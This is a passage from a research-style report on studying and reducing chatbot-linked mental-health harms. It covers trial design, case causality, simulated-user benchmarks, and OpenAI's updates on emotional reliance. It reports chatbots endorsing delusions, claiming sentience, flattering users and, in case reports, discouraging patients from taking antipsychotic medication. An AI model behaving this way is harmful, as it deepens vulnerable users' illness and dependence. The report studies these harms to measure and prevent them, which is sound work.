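If none of 800 people had a crisis, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 800, which is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval by the rule of three. A rate that high would mean 3,750 crises among a million similar users.

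Recruiting more people is difficult. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million registered voters and enrolled 4,423. At that rate, a trial of 47,000 people would need more than 50 million invitations. Researchers could instead recruit people at higher risk, such as those who already use a companion app every day. Crises would be more common in this group, so a smaller trial could detect an increase, but the researchers would be exposing the people most likely to be harmed.

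### Protecting participants

A trial that exposes people to a possible harm has to limit the exposure and monitor participants for signs of harm. The team that studied relationship-seeking AI put a "Report Harm" button in every conversation, which ended the session and alerted the researchers. Participants used it only for technical problems. They received educational material each week, and at the end the team explained the aims of the research and gave them resources on relationships with AI. Velez and colleagues set up automatic alerts for unsafe conversations so that staff could respond.

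A button helps participants who notice that a conversation has gone wrong, but it does little for someone who is becoming dependent and enjoys every conversation, or who believes a chatbot that confirms a delusion. Researchers therefore also need regular questionnaires, automatic checks of the messages and a clinician who can contact participants.

Researchers should write two kinds of stopping rule before the trial begins. The first sets when a participant must stop using the chatbot, for example after expressing an intention to attempt suicide or after a sharp worsening in a depression score. That participant should still receive help and follow-up surveys. They should also stay in the analysis, because dropping everyone who became unwell could make the most harmful version look safe.

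The other kind of rule determines when to stop the whole trial. A small independent board can see which group each person is in and compare serious events between the groups as they happen. Suppose six people in a trial with two equal groups have a crisis, and all six are in the group with the warm chatbot. If the chatbots were equally safe, the probability of that would be 1 in 64, and the board might reasonably stop the trial. But if the board checked the data five times and used the usual 5% threshold each time, it would have about a 14% chance of a false alarm. Boards therefore normally set stricter thresholds for early checks, although they may accept more false alarms when the possible harm is a death.

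Consent is difficult because telling people exactly what a trial is about can change how they behave. Velez and colleagues warned participants that they might meet persuasive information, which may have made some of them more sceptical. The companion-app researchers asked for people's chat logs only at the end, so that participants would not write with the researchers in mind, and people could refuse. The sycophancy trial raises a harder question because the researchers chose topics where uncritical agreement could harm people, including neglecting sleep and unhealthy ways of coping. People already receive such replies from ordinary chatbots, which is some defence, but a research team is responsible for the replies it designs.

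Researchers also have to plan for the end of the trial, when people lose a chatbot they may have grown attached to. The companion-app team surveyed people again four weeks later and got replies from 133 of the 155 who had finished. Velez and colleagues cancelled their second follow-up survey because the first had found such a small effect on opinions. That was reasonable in a study of political persuasion, but in a trial of attachment, some participants may most need help in the weeks after they lose the chatbot.

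## Judging the cause and turning a finding into a test

Trials are too small to catch rare crises, so evidence about what causes these crises has to start with individual cases. An investigator checks whether chatbot use came before the harm, what else could explain the harm, whether the chatbot's words match what happened, and whether the person improved after stopping.

Drug-safety specialists ask similar questions about side effects. They call improvement after stopping a drug a *dechallenge*, and the return of the problem after restarting it a *rechallenge*. *Cyclin-dependent kinase 4/6 inhibitors and interstitial lung disease*, a study of cancer drugs, uses a grading system adapted from the World Health Organization's. A case is "highly probable" if the timing fits, no other drug explains the problem, and the patient improved after stopping the drug. It is "certain" only if the problem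 also returned when the patient restarted the drug.

*From Pharmacological Trigger to Manic State*, which examines drug-induced mania, treats timing as the weakest of these clues and rechallenge as the strongest. Improvement after stopping the drug is less informative than it seems, because manic episodes can end on their own and doctors often start another treatment at the same time.

### Judging a single case

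*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He took psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, then slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length to ChatGPT. He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected. The transcript he gave his doctors closely matches his delusions. ChatGPT told him he might be "a prototype for what's next" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed, although it also advised him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan.

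The transcript begins after he took the drugs, which could explain the mania on their own. He improved in hospital while staff kept him off ChatGPT, but they also gave him medication and restored his sleep. Shah and Morrin reasonably conclude that the drugs are the more likely cause and that the chatbot's contribution is speculative.

A chatbot can be a good explanation for why treatment was delayed even when it is a poor explanation for why the illness began. In this case, the man refused the antipsychotic in the emergency department and said that the chatbot's advice had influenced him, and the transcript contains that advice.

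The same distinction matters in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026). The 19-year-old patient was already being treated for psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah, which encouraged him to skip doses. His doctors switched him to long-acting injections, and he agreed to delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and use it only for brief supervised tasks. His delusions weakened over about three months. The injections alone could account for this improvement, since they work even if a chatbot encourages him to skip pills.

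*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that resembles a rechallenge, but too much had changed to identify what caused the relapse. A woman with no history of psychosis became delusional during heavy chatbot use and recovered in hospital on an antipsychotic. Three months later the delusions returned. By then she had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted prescription stimulants, and she was still using chatbots heavily.

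Investigators sometimes turn such judgements into a score. *Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia* applies the Naranjo scale, a questionnaire that adds or subtracts points for each clue. The case scored 4, or "possible". If the doctors had decided that no other drug could explain the psychosis, it would have scored 7, or "probable". Chatbot cases nearly always involve a similar dispute about other causes, so an investigator who scores one should publish the answer to every question along with the total.

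### When the evidence disagrees

Agreement between studies is most convincing when the studies have different weaknesses. News reports and logs from a support group both come from people who say a chatbot harmed them, so their agreement adds little. Agreement between a panel study and a trial adds more, because the panel study tracks how people choose to use chatbots and the trial controls for confounding. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining trials, studies of natural use and simulations for this reason.

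When results conflict, researchers should first check whether the studies measured the same thing. Folk and Dunn's panel linked more chatbot use to later emotional isolation, while the relationship-seeking trial found no average change in social health. Both results could be right, because the panel compared more use with less and the trial compared warm chatbots with cold ones.

If a trial and an observational study match in exposure, outcome, participants and length, the trial gives the better estimate of the average effect. But researchers can still learn little from it about rare harms or about people whose reactions differ from the average.

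### Claims of sentience, from cases to trials

A chatbot's claims to be sentient are a useful example because all four kinds of evidence are relevant to them, but none establishes whether the claims cause harm.

*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) lists belief in a sentient or god-like AI as one of three main themes in reported cases of psychosis associated with chatbots. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) includes the case of a 35-year-old man in Florida who became convinced that a chatbot called Juliette was sentient and that the company had killed it. Police shot him dead when he charged at them with a knife. He had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, so the chatbot may have supplied the subject of his delusion without causing his illness.

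In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots did make such claims, in about a fifth of their messages. The claims were more common in long conversations but, as with expressions of romance, the logs cannot show whether the claims made conversations longer or longer conversations led to the claims.

Belief in AI consciousness is too common to be a good sign of illness. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a 2026 YouGov poll in which roughly 10% to 20% of US adults thought AI systems were already conscious. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat briefly with a chatbot about everyday topics, and 75% rated it towards the "conscious" end of a scale. But fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when asked an open question about what had made the chatbot seem human or not. The researchers had instructed the chatbot not to claim human characteristics, so removing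 every claim of sentience would probably not make the belief disappear.

The four panels described earlier tracked chatbot use, dependence and perceived support, but not whether people believed the chatbot was sentient. Researchers could add a question about this belief to each survey and use donated chats to date the chatbot's first claim to be sentient. If people usually came to believe the claim after the chatbot made it, and then withdrew from friends, the claim would look more like a cause. If distress usually came first, the belief might be a symptom of it.

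The relationship-seeking trial made the chatbot express more feeling, but it also increased everything else that makes a chatbot warm. In their second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied the chatbot's name, tone and warmth, and ratings of its consciousness did not change. Neither study tested the effect of claiming to have feelings on its own. To do that, researchers could give two groups equally warm chatbots, one that says it has feelings when the subject comes up and one that says it is a program. They would exclude people with a history of psychosis and measure belief, attachment and how much weight people gave the chatbot's advice compared with a friend's.

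For now, a model's claims to be sentient are a plausible contributor to harm in vulnerable people. That is enough reason to test models for such claims, but not enough to tell the public that the claims cause psychosis.

### Finding the part to change

A developer who wants fewer claims of sentience has to find out what causes them. The most direct way is to change one part of the system at a time and repeat the same conversations.

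| Part | How it could contribute | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | People who rate replies during training reward the ones that please them | Compare versions of the model saved before and after that training |
| Instructions | A hidden prompt tells the model to act as a devoted friend | Keep the model and change the prompt |
| Memory and history | The model stays consistent with a claim it made earlier | Turn memory off, or edit the earlier claim out |
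| Interface | A voice or a typing delay suggests a person | Show people the same words in a plainer form |
| Access | Nightly use gives the belief more chances to grow | Randomly assign limits on use |

There is evidence for several of these. Au Yeung and colleagues describe research in which raters preferred replies that matched their own beliefs, whether or not the replies were accurate. Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's own earlier messages did most to keep delusional content going. They warn that training models to be more consistent, which developers usually want, could make this worse.

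The product around a model also matters. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-4o on the ChatGPT website and through the API, the connection that programmers use. Through the API, it showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as escalating the drama or reinforcing delusions. On the website, it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. OpenAI describes the two versions as matching, so hidden instructions or filters may explain the gap, but outsiders cannot confirm that the models were identical.

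### Choosing what to fix first

Developers cannot fix everything at once, so they can compare targets by how bad the harm is, how often the behaviour occurs, how strong the evidence is that the behaviour causes the harm, and what users would lose if it were changed. The judgements in this table are rough and draw on the studies described so far.

| Behaviour | Severity | Frequency | Evidence of cause | What users would lose |
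|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm | Can be fatal | Rare | Cases and logs | Almost nothing |
| Endorsing delusions | Can end in hospital | Rare overall, common in spirals | Cases and logs | Very little |
| Claiming sentience | Uncertain | Unknown in ordinary use | Cases and logs | Some role-play and companionship |
| Seeking a relationship | Mild on average over a month | Common | A trial shows more attachment but no worse health | A small lift in mood after each chat |
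| Saying "I" | No harm shown | More than half of messages | Experiments on perception and trust only | Natural-sounding replies |

Weak evidence of cause should lower a target's priority without removing it from the list. Suppose a chatbot endorses the delusions of 2,000 users a year. If this contributes to illness, 50 of them will end up in hospital because of it. If researchers think there is a 40% chance that it contributes, the expected number is 20. Users lose little when a chatbot stops endorsing delusions, so a 40% chance is enough to justify that change. Making every chatbot colder would be a loss for many people who are well, so a developer should want stronger evidence before doing it.

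### Removing human-like cues does not always help

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' second cross-national experiment gives reasons to doubt that removing human-like cues is an easy way to reduce attachment and misplaced trust. It varied design cues, such as the chatbot's name and casual tone, separately from sociable conversation, such as empathy and friendly follow-up questions.

With both sets turned up, people sent more messages, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The chatbot also wrote more, so its longer replies may have prolonged the conversations. As described earlier, trust in the points game did not change, and people did not rate the chatbot as more competent or intelligent.

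The averages hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like versions made people more likely to want to use the chatbot again, see it as a friend and say they trusted it. In Japan, the version with human-like design but little sociable conversation had the opposite effect on all three. A company that removed the chatbot's name and casual tone in every country might reduce attachment in Brazil but increase it in Japan.

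These national results are only leads. With about 100 users per version in each country, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The researchers compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries. About five of those 108 comparisons would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. A single everyday conversation also cannot show how removing cues would affect someone who already depends on a chatbot.

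Some of the qualities that make a chatbot seem human also make it useful. When people in the first experiment explained their impressions, they most often mentioned how well the conversation flowed (32.1%) and whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24.4%). A developer could easily remove the chatbot's name but would not want to remove these qualities.

### Building a repeatable test

Once a developer has chosen a behaviour, it needs a test it can run on every new version. The main choices are the scenario, the simulated user, the length and the scoring.

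**Scenario.** Archiwaranguprok and colleagues started from 18 real cases, three for each of six harms, including suicide, psychosis and addiction. They paired each case with 24 combinations of age, gender and income and wrote five variations of each pairing, for a total of 2,160 scenarios. Ibrahim and colleagues built their test, AnthroBench, from 120 simple questions, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?", and adapted each to eight situations, for a total of 960 opening messages.

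Scenarios should include hints as well as plain statements. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a study in which chatbots were especially likely to reinforce delusions that users expressed indirectly. A test for claims of sentience could include a user who asks directly whether the chatbot is sentient, one who assumes it has feelings, and one who is grieving after an update. It should also include a novelist who wants dialogue for a robot, to check that the model doesn't refuse legitimate requests.

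In AnthroBench, the simulated user reacts to each reply, which is realistic but gives each chatbot a different conversation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues wrote the user's messages in advance, so every chatbot faced the same ones. Because their simulated user gets worse however good the replies are, the test can grade the replies but cannot show whether they would have helped.

DelusionEval, a test that Moore and colleagues built from real chat logs, has a new model answer real users' messages. The researchers score each answer but leave it out of the conversation, and the next message comes from the original log. The conversation history is real, but it contains another chatbot's replies, and the new model might never have let the conversation get that far.

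Replays may also leave out memory or instructions that the original chatbots had. When the researchers reran GPT-4o, it showed delusional behaviours in 50.3% of replies, compared with 86.2% in the original logs, most of which came from GPT-4o. Some drop was likely anyway, because the researchers had deliberately picked harmful conversations.

The test needs to last long enough for the behaviour to appear. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) places early delusional ideas in turns 4 to 6 and fixed beliefs in turns 7 to 9, but real chat histories are far longer. In DelusionEval, each extra 100 messages of history raised the rate of relationship-building behaviours by about 6 percentage points and of delusional ones by about 4, and made models about 4 points less likely to discourage harm. It had no clear effect on sycophancy. These estimates control for how often the chatbot had already shown the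 behaviour, so the length of the history itself seems to matter.

The stage of the crisis matters as well as the number of messages. In simulations from *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a delusional storyline raised the odds of models intervening by 62% when distress was mild, but made them less likely to intervene in the most dangerous phase. A test that stopped at mild distress would make the models look safer than they are.

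**Scoring.** AnthroBench used three judge models from different companies. Each judge rated every message three times, and a behaviour counted only if at least two judges found it. Human graders are also an imperfect standard. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, two human graders' scores for individual behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41, and each grader agreed more with GPT-5 than with the other grader.

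The information given to the judge also affects the score. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues gave their judge the scenario, including the harm it was expected to lead to, but not the earlier conversation. The judge therefore could not detect whether a chatbot had already urged the user to see a doctor, and including the expected harm may have made bland replies look dangerous.

Researchers can check a scoring method by trying it on a model known to behave badly. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (Chia, Wong and Pan, 2026) describes how such models were built by pushing ordinary ones towards traits such as unhealthy forms of support. If a test cannot distinguish a model like that from the original, its scores mean little.

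The developer also needs about 1,140 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in claims of sentience from 4% of conversations to 2%. Counting messages instead of conversations would exaggerate the precision, because messages in the same conversation resemble one another.

**Comparison with people.** A score helps prevent harm only if it predicts something that happens to users. People rated AnthroBench's high-scoring chatbot as more human-like and were more likely to describe it in their own words as if it were a person. The next step would be to give people several versions with different scores and measure attachment, sleep or time with friends. The developer should include versions in the middle of the range, where attachment peaked in the relationship-seeking trial.

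### What the tests have found

Kirgis and colleagues built their study on Spiral-Bench, a test by the researcher Sam Paech. The language model Kimi K2 plays an impressionable user in 30 conversations on subjects such as conspiracies, mania and AI consciousness. GPT-5 grades the tested model's replies on nine behaviours, including pushback, help referral and claims of consciousness. The Decoder reported the test's first scores in 2025.

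| Test | Length of each conversation | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| AnthroBench | 5 turns | Four models from 2024 behaved alike, and seemed most human-like when users wanted friendship or life coaching |
| Spiral-Bench | 20 turns | GPT-5 and o3 scored over 86 for safety, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4 |
| Simulations from 18 cases | 3 to 5 stages, with 3 to 5 messages each | GPT-5's replies improved the situation 86.7% of the time, and those of Euryale, a model popular for role-play, 25.8% |
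| DelusionEval | Up to 20 messages | Delusional behaviours ranged from 11.2% of replies for GPT-5.4 mini to 70% for a version of Grok 4.20 |

Models differed widely in three of the four tests, which suggests that developers can do a great deal about these behaviours. Newer or larger models were not always better. In DelusionEval, the rate of relationship-building behaviours was 13.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27.0% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7.

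Across 157,054 turns in the simulations from real cases, chatbots responded worse to the early signs of trouble than to most later stages, which matters for slow harms. Excluding neutral replies, 52.1% of replies improved the situation in the first stage of a crisis, compared with 65.4% in the fourth. Chatbots may have learned to recognise an open emergency but not the signs that one is developing.

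Exact scores and rankings deserve less confidence. *AI induced psychosis* (2025) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but well with a different set of simulated users. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model twice, two months apart, and its behaviour reversed completely. Researchers should therefore publish the date, the interface and the simulated user with each score, and developers should test the product that people use.

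### Objections to simulated users

Mitchell and colleagues raise three objections to simulated users. The first is that simulations become less realistic as they go on, and most cover only a few sessions. In AnthroBench, crowdworkers rated the simulated user 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness, higher than the chatbots it talked to, but they judged only five turns. Researchers can limit this drift by starting from a real history, and can have people rate the late turns separately. Neither would make a simulated year believable, so evidence about slow changes in someone's life still has to come from studies of people.

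Simulated users can also be stereotypes. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that the odds of a helpful reply were 23.5% lower for elderly users than for other adults. The chatbots may treat elderly people worse, or GPT-5, which wrote the users' messages, may have given its elderly characters different problems. *AI Psychosis* (2026) gives the simulator samples of a real person's writing to imitate, which should help with style but cannot give it that person's experiences. Rerunning the test with other simulators is a useful check. When Ibrahim and colleagues did this for some of their models, the ranking of the broad behaviours stayed the same, but Claude 4 Sonnet's results changed.

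The hardest objection to answer is that simulations cannot reveal harms nobody has thought of, because the simulator can draw only on its training data. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Require User-Centered Auditing* (2026) adds that when a system adapts to each person, what counts as harmful depends on that person's history, so researchers cannot fully define harm in advance.

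This is a good reason not to use simulations to discover harms, but they are still useful for checking that known harms have not returned. A developer can run them before release, when no user is at risk, and add a scenario whenever complaints, clinics or chat logs reveal a new kind of case. For the student who gave up her weekly dinner, the simulated user might ask every night how to answer her friends, and the developer would score whether the chatbot ever encourages her to go and see them. Finding out whether such encouragement leads students to see their friends would take a study of real students.

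## Mitigations aimed at human-like behaviour and emotional dependence

A developer whose tests show that a model encourages dependence can retrain the model, add prompts to the conversation, watch for risk that builds up across conversations, or restrict who can use the product. Each option has a downside for users, ranging from a less pleasant tone to the loss of a companion.

### OpenAI's October 2025 update

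OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an unusually full account of one such change, an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. The update dealt with psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and what the company calls emotional reliance.

OpenAI first estimated how common each problem was. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and these signs appeared in 0.03% of messages. The company warns that small changes in method can greatly alter such figures.

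Its staff then wrote detailed definitions of good and bad replies. The definitions for emotional reliance distinguish healthy engagement from patterns such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The student who gave up her weekly dinner might well fit that pattern, but the model could detect this only if she mentioned the dinner.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal replies, rating different models' replies or advising on the approach. OpenAI used the definitions to retrain the model and track its performance. In one published example, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to people. The model replies that it is there to add to what people give, not to replace them, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

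The same reply includes "I'm really glad you enjoy talking with me", which claims a feeling even though the reply discourages dependence. A developer who wants to reduce both problems needs to define and test for each one separately.

OpenAI measured the result in three ways. A bad reply here is one that did not fully meet OpenAI's definitions or that clinicians judged undesirable.

| Problem | Estimated fall in bad replies in real use | Failures on an automated test, before and after | Fall in bad replies according to clinicians |
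|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 73% and 8% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 23% and 9% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 50% and 3% | 42% |

The three measures give very different results for emotional reliance. The unrounded scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) imply that failures on the automated test fell by 95%, more than twice the improvement that clinicians saw. This may be partly because the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the automated test compared it with the August version of GPT-5.

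The design of the automated test may also have exaggerated the improvement. OpenAI built the test from cases that its existing models handled badly, which gave the August version a low starting score. A language model graded the replies against company policy. Because OpenAI had also trained the new model on its definitions of good replies, a high score partly measures how well the model had learned those definitions.

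The clinicians provide a more independent check, although they were working with OpenAI. They agreed on 71% to 77% of replies. If each had judged half the replies to be bad, they would have agreed half the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only 0.42 to 0.54. Replies are hard to evaluate partly because experts do not fully agree on what a good one is.

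OpenAI ran all these measurements on its own product, and measured only ChatGPT's replies. The results don't show whether users became less attached, slept better or saw more of their friends, so an 80% fall in bad replies might not reduce the number of people dependent on ChatGPT.

The updated model was also slightly less accurate. On a test of about 4,000 factual questions, correct answers fell from 46% to 44% and made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. The work on sensitive conversations may not have caused this, but the drop is still a good reason to rerun ordinary tests after a safety update.

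Users noticed a related change more. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) had announced that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged "strong reactions" from GPT-4o users in a post quoted by Willison (2025). The system could switch models for a single message, and ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. Someone attached to GPT-4o could mention a bad day and get an answer in a different voice. Personality changes have distressed users before.

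### How OpenAI tested emotional reliance in 2026

OpenAI has since included emotional reliance in its standard pre-release tests, starting with the system card for GPT-5.1. By August 2026 it was also running a test in which simulated users respond to the model and try to draw out bad replies. This test measures the share of all the model's replies that comply with policy, whereas the standard tests score only the last reply in a conversation. The simulated-user scores are therefore not comparable with those from October 2025.

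OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the new default for paying users, scored 96.1% for emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI describes the two as comparable because the difference was not statistically significant. But the observed share of bad replies rose from 1.1% to 3.9%. If each reply failed independently, a 20-reply conversation would have a 20% chance of containing a bad reply with the old model and a 55% chance with the new one. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make both figures lower.

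The new model did significantly worse on self-harm, where its score fell from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI released it anyway, because experiments with real users had found no increase in bad replies on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. The company said it would investigate why the results differed.

The simulated users may have been unrealistically difficult, or the experiments may have included too few relevant conversations. At the rate OpenAI estimated in 2025, about 300 in a million messages would show signs of emotional attachment. Even if the test's failure rates applied to all of them, the old model would give about three bad replies and the new one about 12. A few false alarms from the detector could easily hide that difference.

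OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the simulated conversations about emotional reliance and on a separate test for users under 18. OpenAI's policy is that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. For users OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18, it also trains the model not to engage in romantic role-play or present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

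### Changing how the model talks

In the chat logs of harmed users, about a fifth of chatbot messages claimed or implied sentience, which is one reason to train models to make fewer such claims. A designer can simply delete some of the human-like cues that Akbulut and colleagues describe, such as an icon that shows the chatbot "typing". But models learn to claim feelings from text written by people, so to reduce these claims a developer usually has to write instructions against them or retrain the model.

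Developers have good reason to stop a chatbot from making unsupported claims that it is conscious, even though some users will believe it is conscious anyway. The rule's main drawback is that it restricts people who enjoy role-play, so it needs an exception for fiction that the user has clearly asked for.

The evidence for limiting warmth is stronger, because the warmer chatbots in the relationship-seeking trial made people more attached without improving their average health. With these limits, users would lose a small lift in mood after each conversation.

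Warmth can also make a model less accurate and more sycophantic, according to *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The researchers' instructions for warmer replies were to show empathy for the person's situation, offer reassurance, validate feelings and use the informal tone of a trusted friend, while preserving every factual detail.

That last instruction makes the result more worrying, because if the warm examples kept their facts, the models did not simply learn errors from them. A plausible explanation is that people who comfort others often avoid contradicting them, so a model that learns to comfort also learns not to contradict. In the relationship-seeking trial, increasing that behaviour also made the model much more sycophantic, which fits this explanation.

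Developers should therefore retest accuracy whenever they change a model's tone. The finding does not show that making an ordinary assistant colder would make it more accurate, and a cold reply could be a poor choice for someone in crisis. In another of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user says that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the fear, then says clearly that no aircraft can do this. Training a model to sympathise with a feeling while disputing a false belief is more precise than training it to be less warm.

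Reducing sycophancy needs a different training signal, because users often give high ratings to replies that agree with them. Immediate ratings can also mislead because much of the early appeal of relationship-seeking chatbots faded within a month. A developer could ask users to rate advice a few weeks later, or ask someone outside a dispute to rate the advice about it. Delayed ratings would take longer to collect and would miss users who had left.

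Users of a less sycophantic chatbot may also feel less understood by it, as people who used the neutral chatbot did in the three-week trial. Some would feel that as a loss, and some would switch to a more flattering product.

### The dispute over reminders

Reminders that a chatbot is an AI are meant to help people who lose sight of that. Liu Xiaochun, a Chinese legal scholar quoted in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), argues that users who begin to confuse virtual bonds with real relationships should see the message "This is a machine, not a real person". Liu would also encourage them to spend more time with friends and family.

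Such a message could help someone who believes that a person is typing the replies. But many attached users already know they are talking to an AI, so the message cannot reduce their attachment by correcting a false belief. Participants in the relationship-seeking trial, for example, grew attached to a companion they knew was an AI.

Reminding users that they are talking to an AI could also harm some of them. A lonely person who has just described a bereavement may take the reminder to mean that nobody is listening. Someone who thinks a company is suppressing a conscious chatbot could see it as proof. People who see the same notice every night may learn to dismiss all notices, including one with a crisis line number. These risks are plausible, but researchers would need to measure how often they occur.

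Whether the reminder helps more people than it upsets depends on who sees it. Suppose, using invented figures, that it corrects 30% of false beliefs and upsets 5% of the people who already knew. Among 1,000 attached users, of whom 100 hold a false belief, it would help 30 people and upset 45. If 400 held the false belief, it would help 120 and upset 30. A company could improve this ratio by showing the reminder only to users whose messages suggest confusion, although it would misjudge some users.

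The longer trials described earlier compared chatbots with different voices, manners and topics, but did not vary reminders that the chatbot is not human. A trial of reminders could recruit people who already use a companion every day and randomly assign them to no reminder, a regular pop-up, or a gentle correction only when they seem confused. Researchers would ask participants about their beliefs before the trial, then measure mood on the same evening, and attachment and time with other people over the following weeks. They should report results separately for people who already knew the companion was not human, because an average across all participants could hide harm to this group.

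The wording of disclaimers is also worth testing. A plain notice from the app avoids the human-like "I" of a chatbot's own disclaimer but interrupts the conversation more abruptly.

### Breaks, slower replies and referrals

Companies and lawmakers have adopted break prompts because they worry about excessive use. ChatGPT suggests a break during long sessions, and California's SB 243 requires reminders at least every three hours for users known to be minors. These prompts inconvenience users little, but they may not reach the people they are meant for. If the student writes to her chatbot for 45 minutes every night, she spends more than five hours a week on it but wouldn't see even a prompt set to appear after two hours.

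Milton and colleagues' survey gives some support to this concern, because session length did not clearly distinguish the young adults who felt dependent from those who didn't. A prompt triggered by the number of nights in a row someone has used the chatbot would reach the student, but it would also annoy people working to a deadline.

A company can test a break prompt by showing it to a random half of eligible users. It should compare the two groups' total use over the next week as well as the length of the session in which the prompt was due, since someone who closes the app may open it again half an hour later.

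Slower replies might also discourage compulsive use, but a delay, like a typing icon, can make a chatbot seem human. A developer who wants to slow users down would do better to show a plain countdown than to have the chatbot appear to think. Either delay would frustrate someone who needs help quickly, so neither should apply in an emergency.

Referring users to other people is the most direct response to dependence. It ranges from asking about a friend to giving a crisis line number or alerting a relative. Zhang Jiyu, a legal scholar quoted by Xinhua, suggests that systems respond supportively to ordinary risks and alert designated contacts only in serious cases. This makes sense because a user can ignore an unnecessary suggestion to call a friend, but a mistaken alert to a parent could reveal a secret or put a young person in danger at home.

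### Monitoring risk across conversations

A model that looks only at the current conversation can miss a pattern that took weeks to form. OpenAI has addressed part of this problem with safety summaries, which bring warning signs from earlier conversations into the current one. In OpenAI's internal tests of everyday chats, people had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. The summaries cover self-harm and harm to others, but OpenAI has not extended them to emotional reliance.

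*Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, September 2026) presents a method that deals directly with users' relationships with chatbots. It divides a relationship into five stages: practical use, attributing thoughts and feelings to the chatbot, adapting to its social role, attachment that extends into daily life, and displacement of human relationships. Picano and Niyato treat the last stage as the harm.

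The method repeats five steps with each message:

1. A small language model looks for four cues: crediting the chatbot with an inner life, treating it as a social partner, disclosing something vulnerable, and putting it in place of other people.
2. The system uses these cues to update its estimate of the user's stage.
3. It considers sequences of future replies, choosing each from five types.
4. It rules out a type of reply if every sequence beginning with it carries too much risk of harm. In one setting, the limit was a 5% chance of reaching the last stage within eight turns. The system checks this under three models of how the user might react.
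5. It picks the type that leaves open the most safe and useful continuations, and a language model writes the reply.

The second step uses Bayes' rule. With only two stages, attached and not attached, the calculation would be:

new estimate = (old estimate × P(cue if attached)) / (old estimate × P(cue if attached) + (1 − old estimate) × P(cue if not attached))

Suppose the system estimates a 20% chance that the student is attached. She then writes that nobody else understands her, a cue that appears in 60% of messages from attached users and 10% of messages from others (invented figures). The new estimate is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08), or 60%. If she sends another similar message, the estimate rises to 90%. A filter that didn't store the first message would start again from 20% and reach only 60%.

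Memory helped in the simulations. In one setting, the planner's best guess at the user's stage was wrong in 44% of turns with memory, compared with 66% when it used only the latest message. Even the lower error rate is high, which is a reason to plan for several possible stages instead of acting on one guess.

To compare replies, Picano and Niyato gave each type a push towards or away from attachment and a score for usefulness.

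| Type of reply | Push towards attachment | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforce companionship | +2 | 1.00 |
| Validate the user | +1 | 0.80 |
| Stay on the task | 0 | 0.60 |
| Challenge a claim | −1 | 0.45 |
| Redirect the user towards people | −2 | 0.25 |

The planner weights each sequence of replies like this:

weight = chance of avoiding harm × e^(total usefulness)

Two replies that reinforce companionship have a total usefulness of 2. If they had a 70% chance of avoiding harm, their weight would be 0.7 × 7.39, or about 5.2. Two replies that stay on the task, with a 97% chance of avoiding harm, would have a weight of 0.97 × 3.32, or about 3.2. Because the riskier sequence would have the higher weight, the planner first removes sequences that exceed the safety limit.

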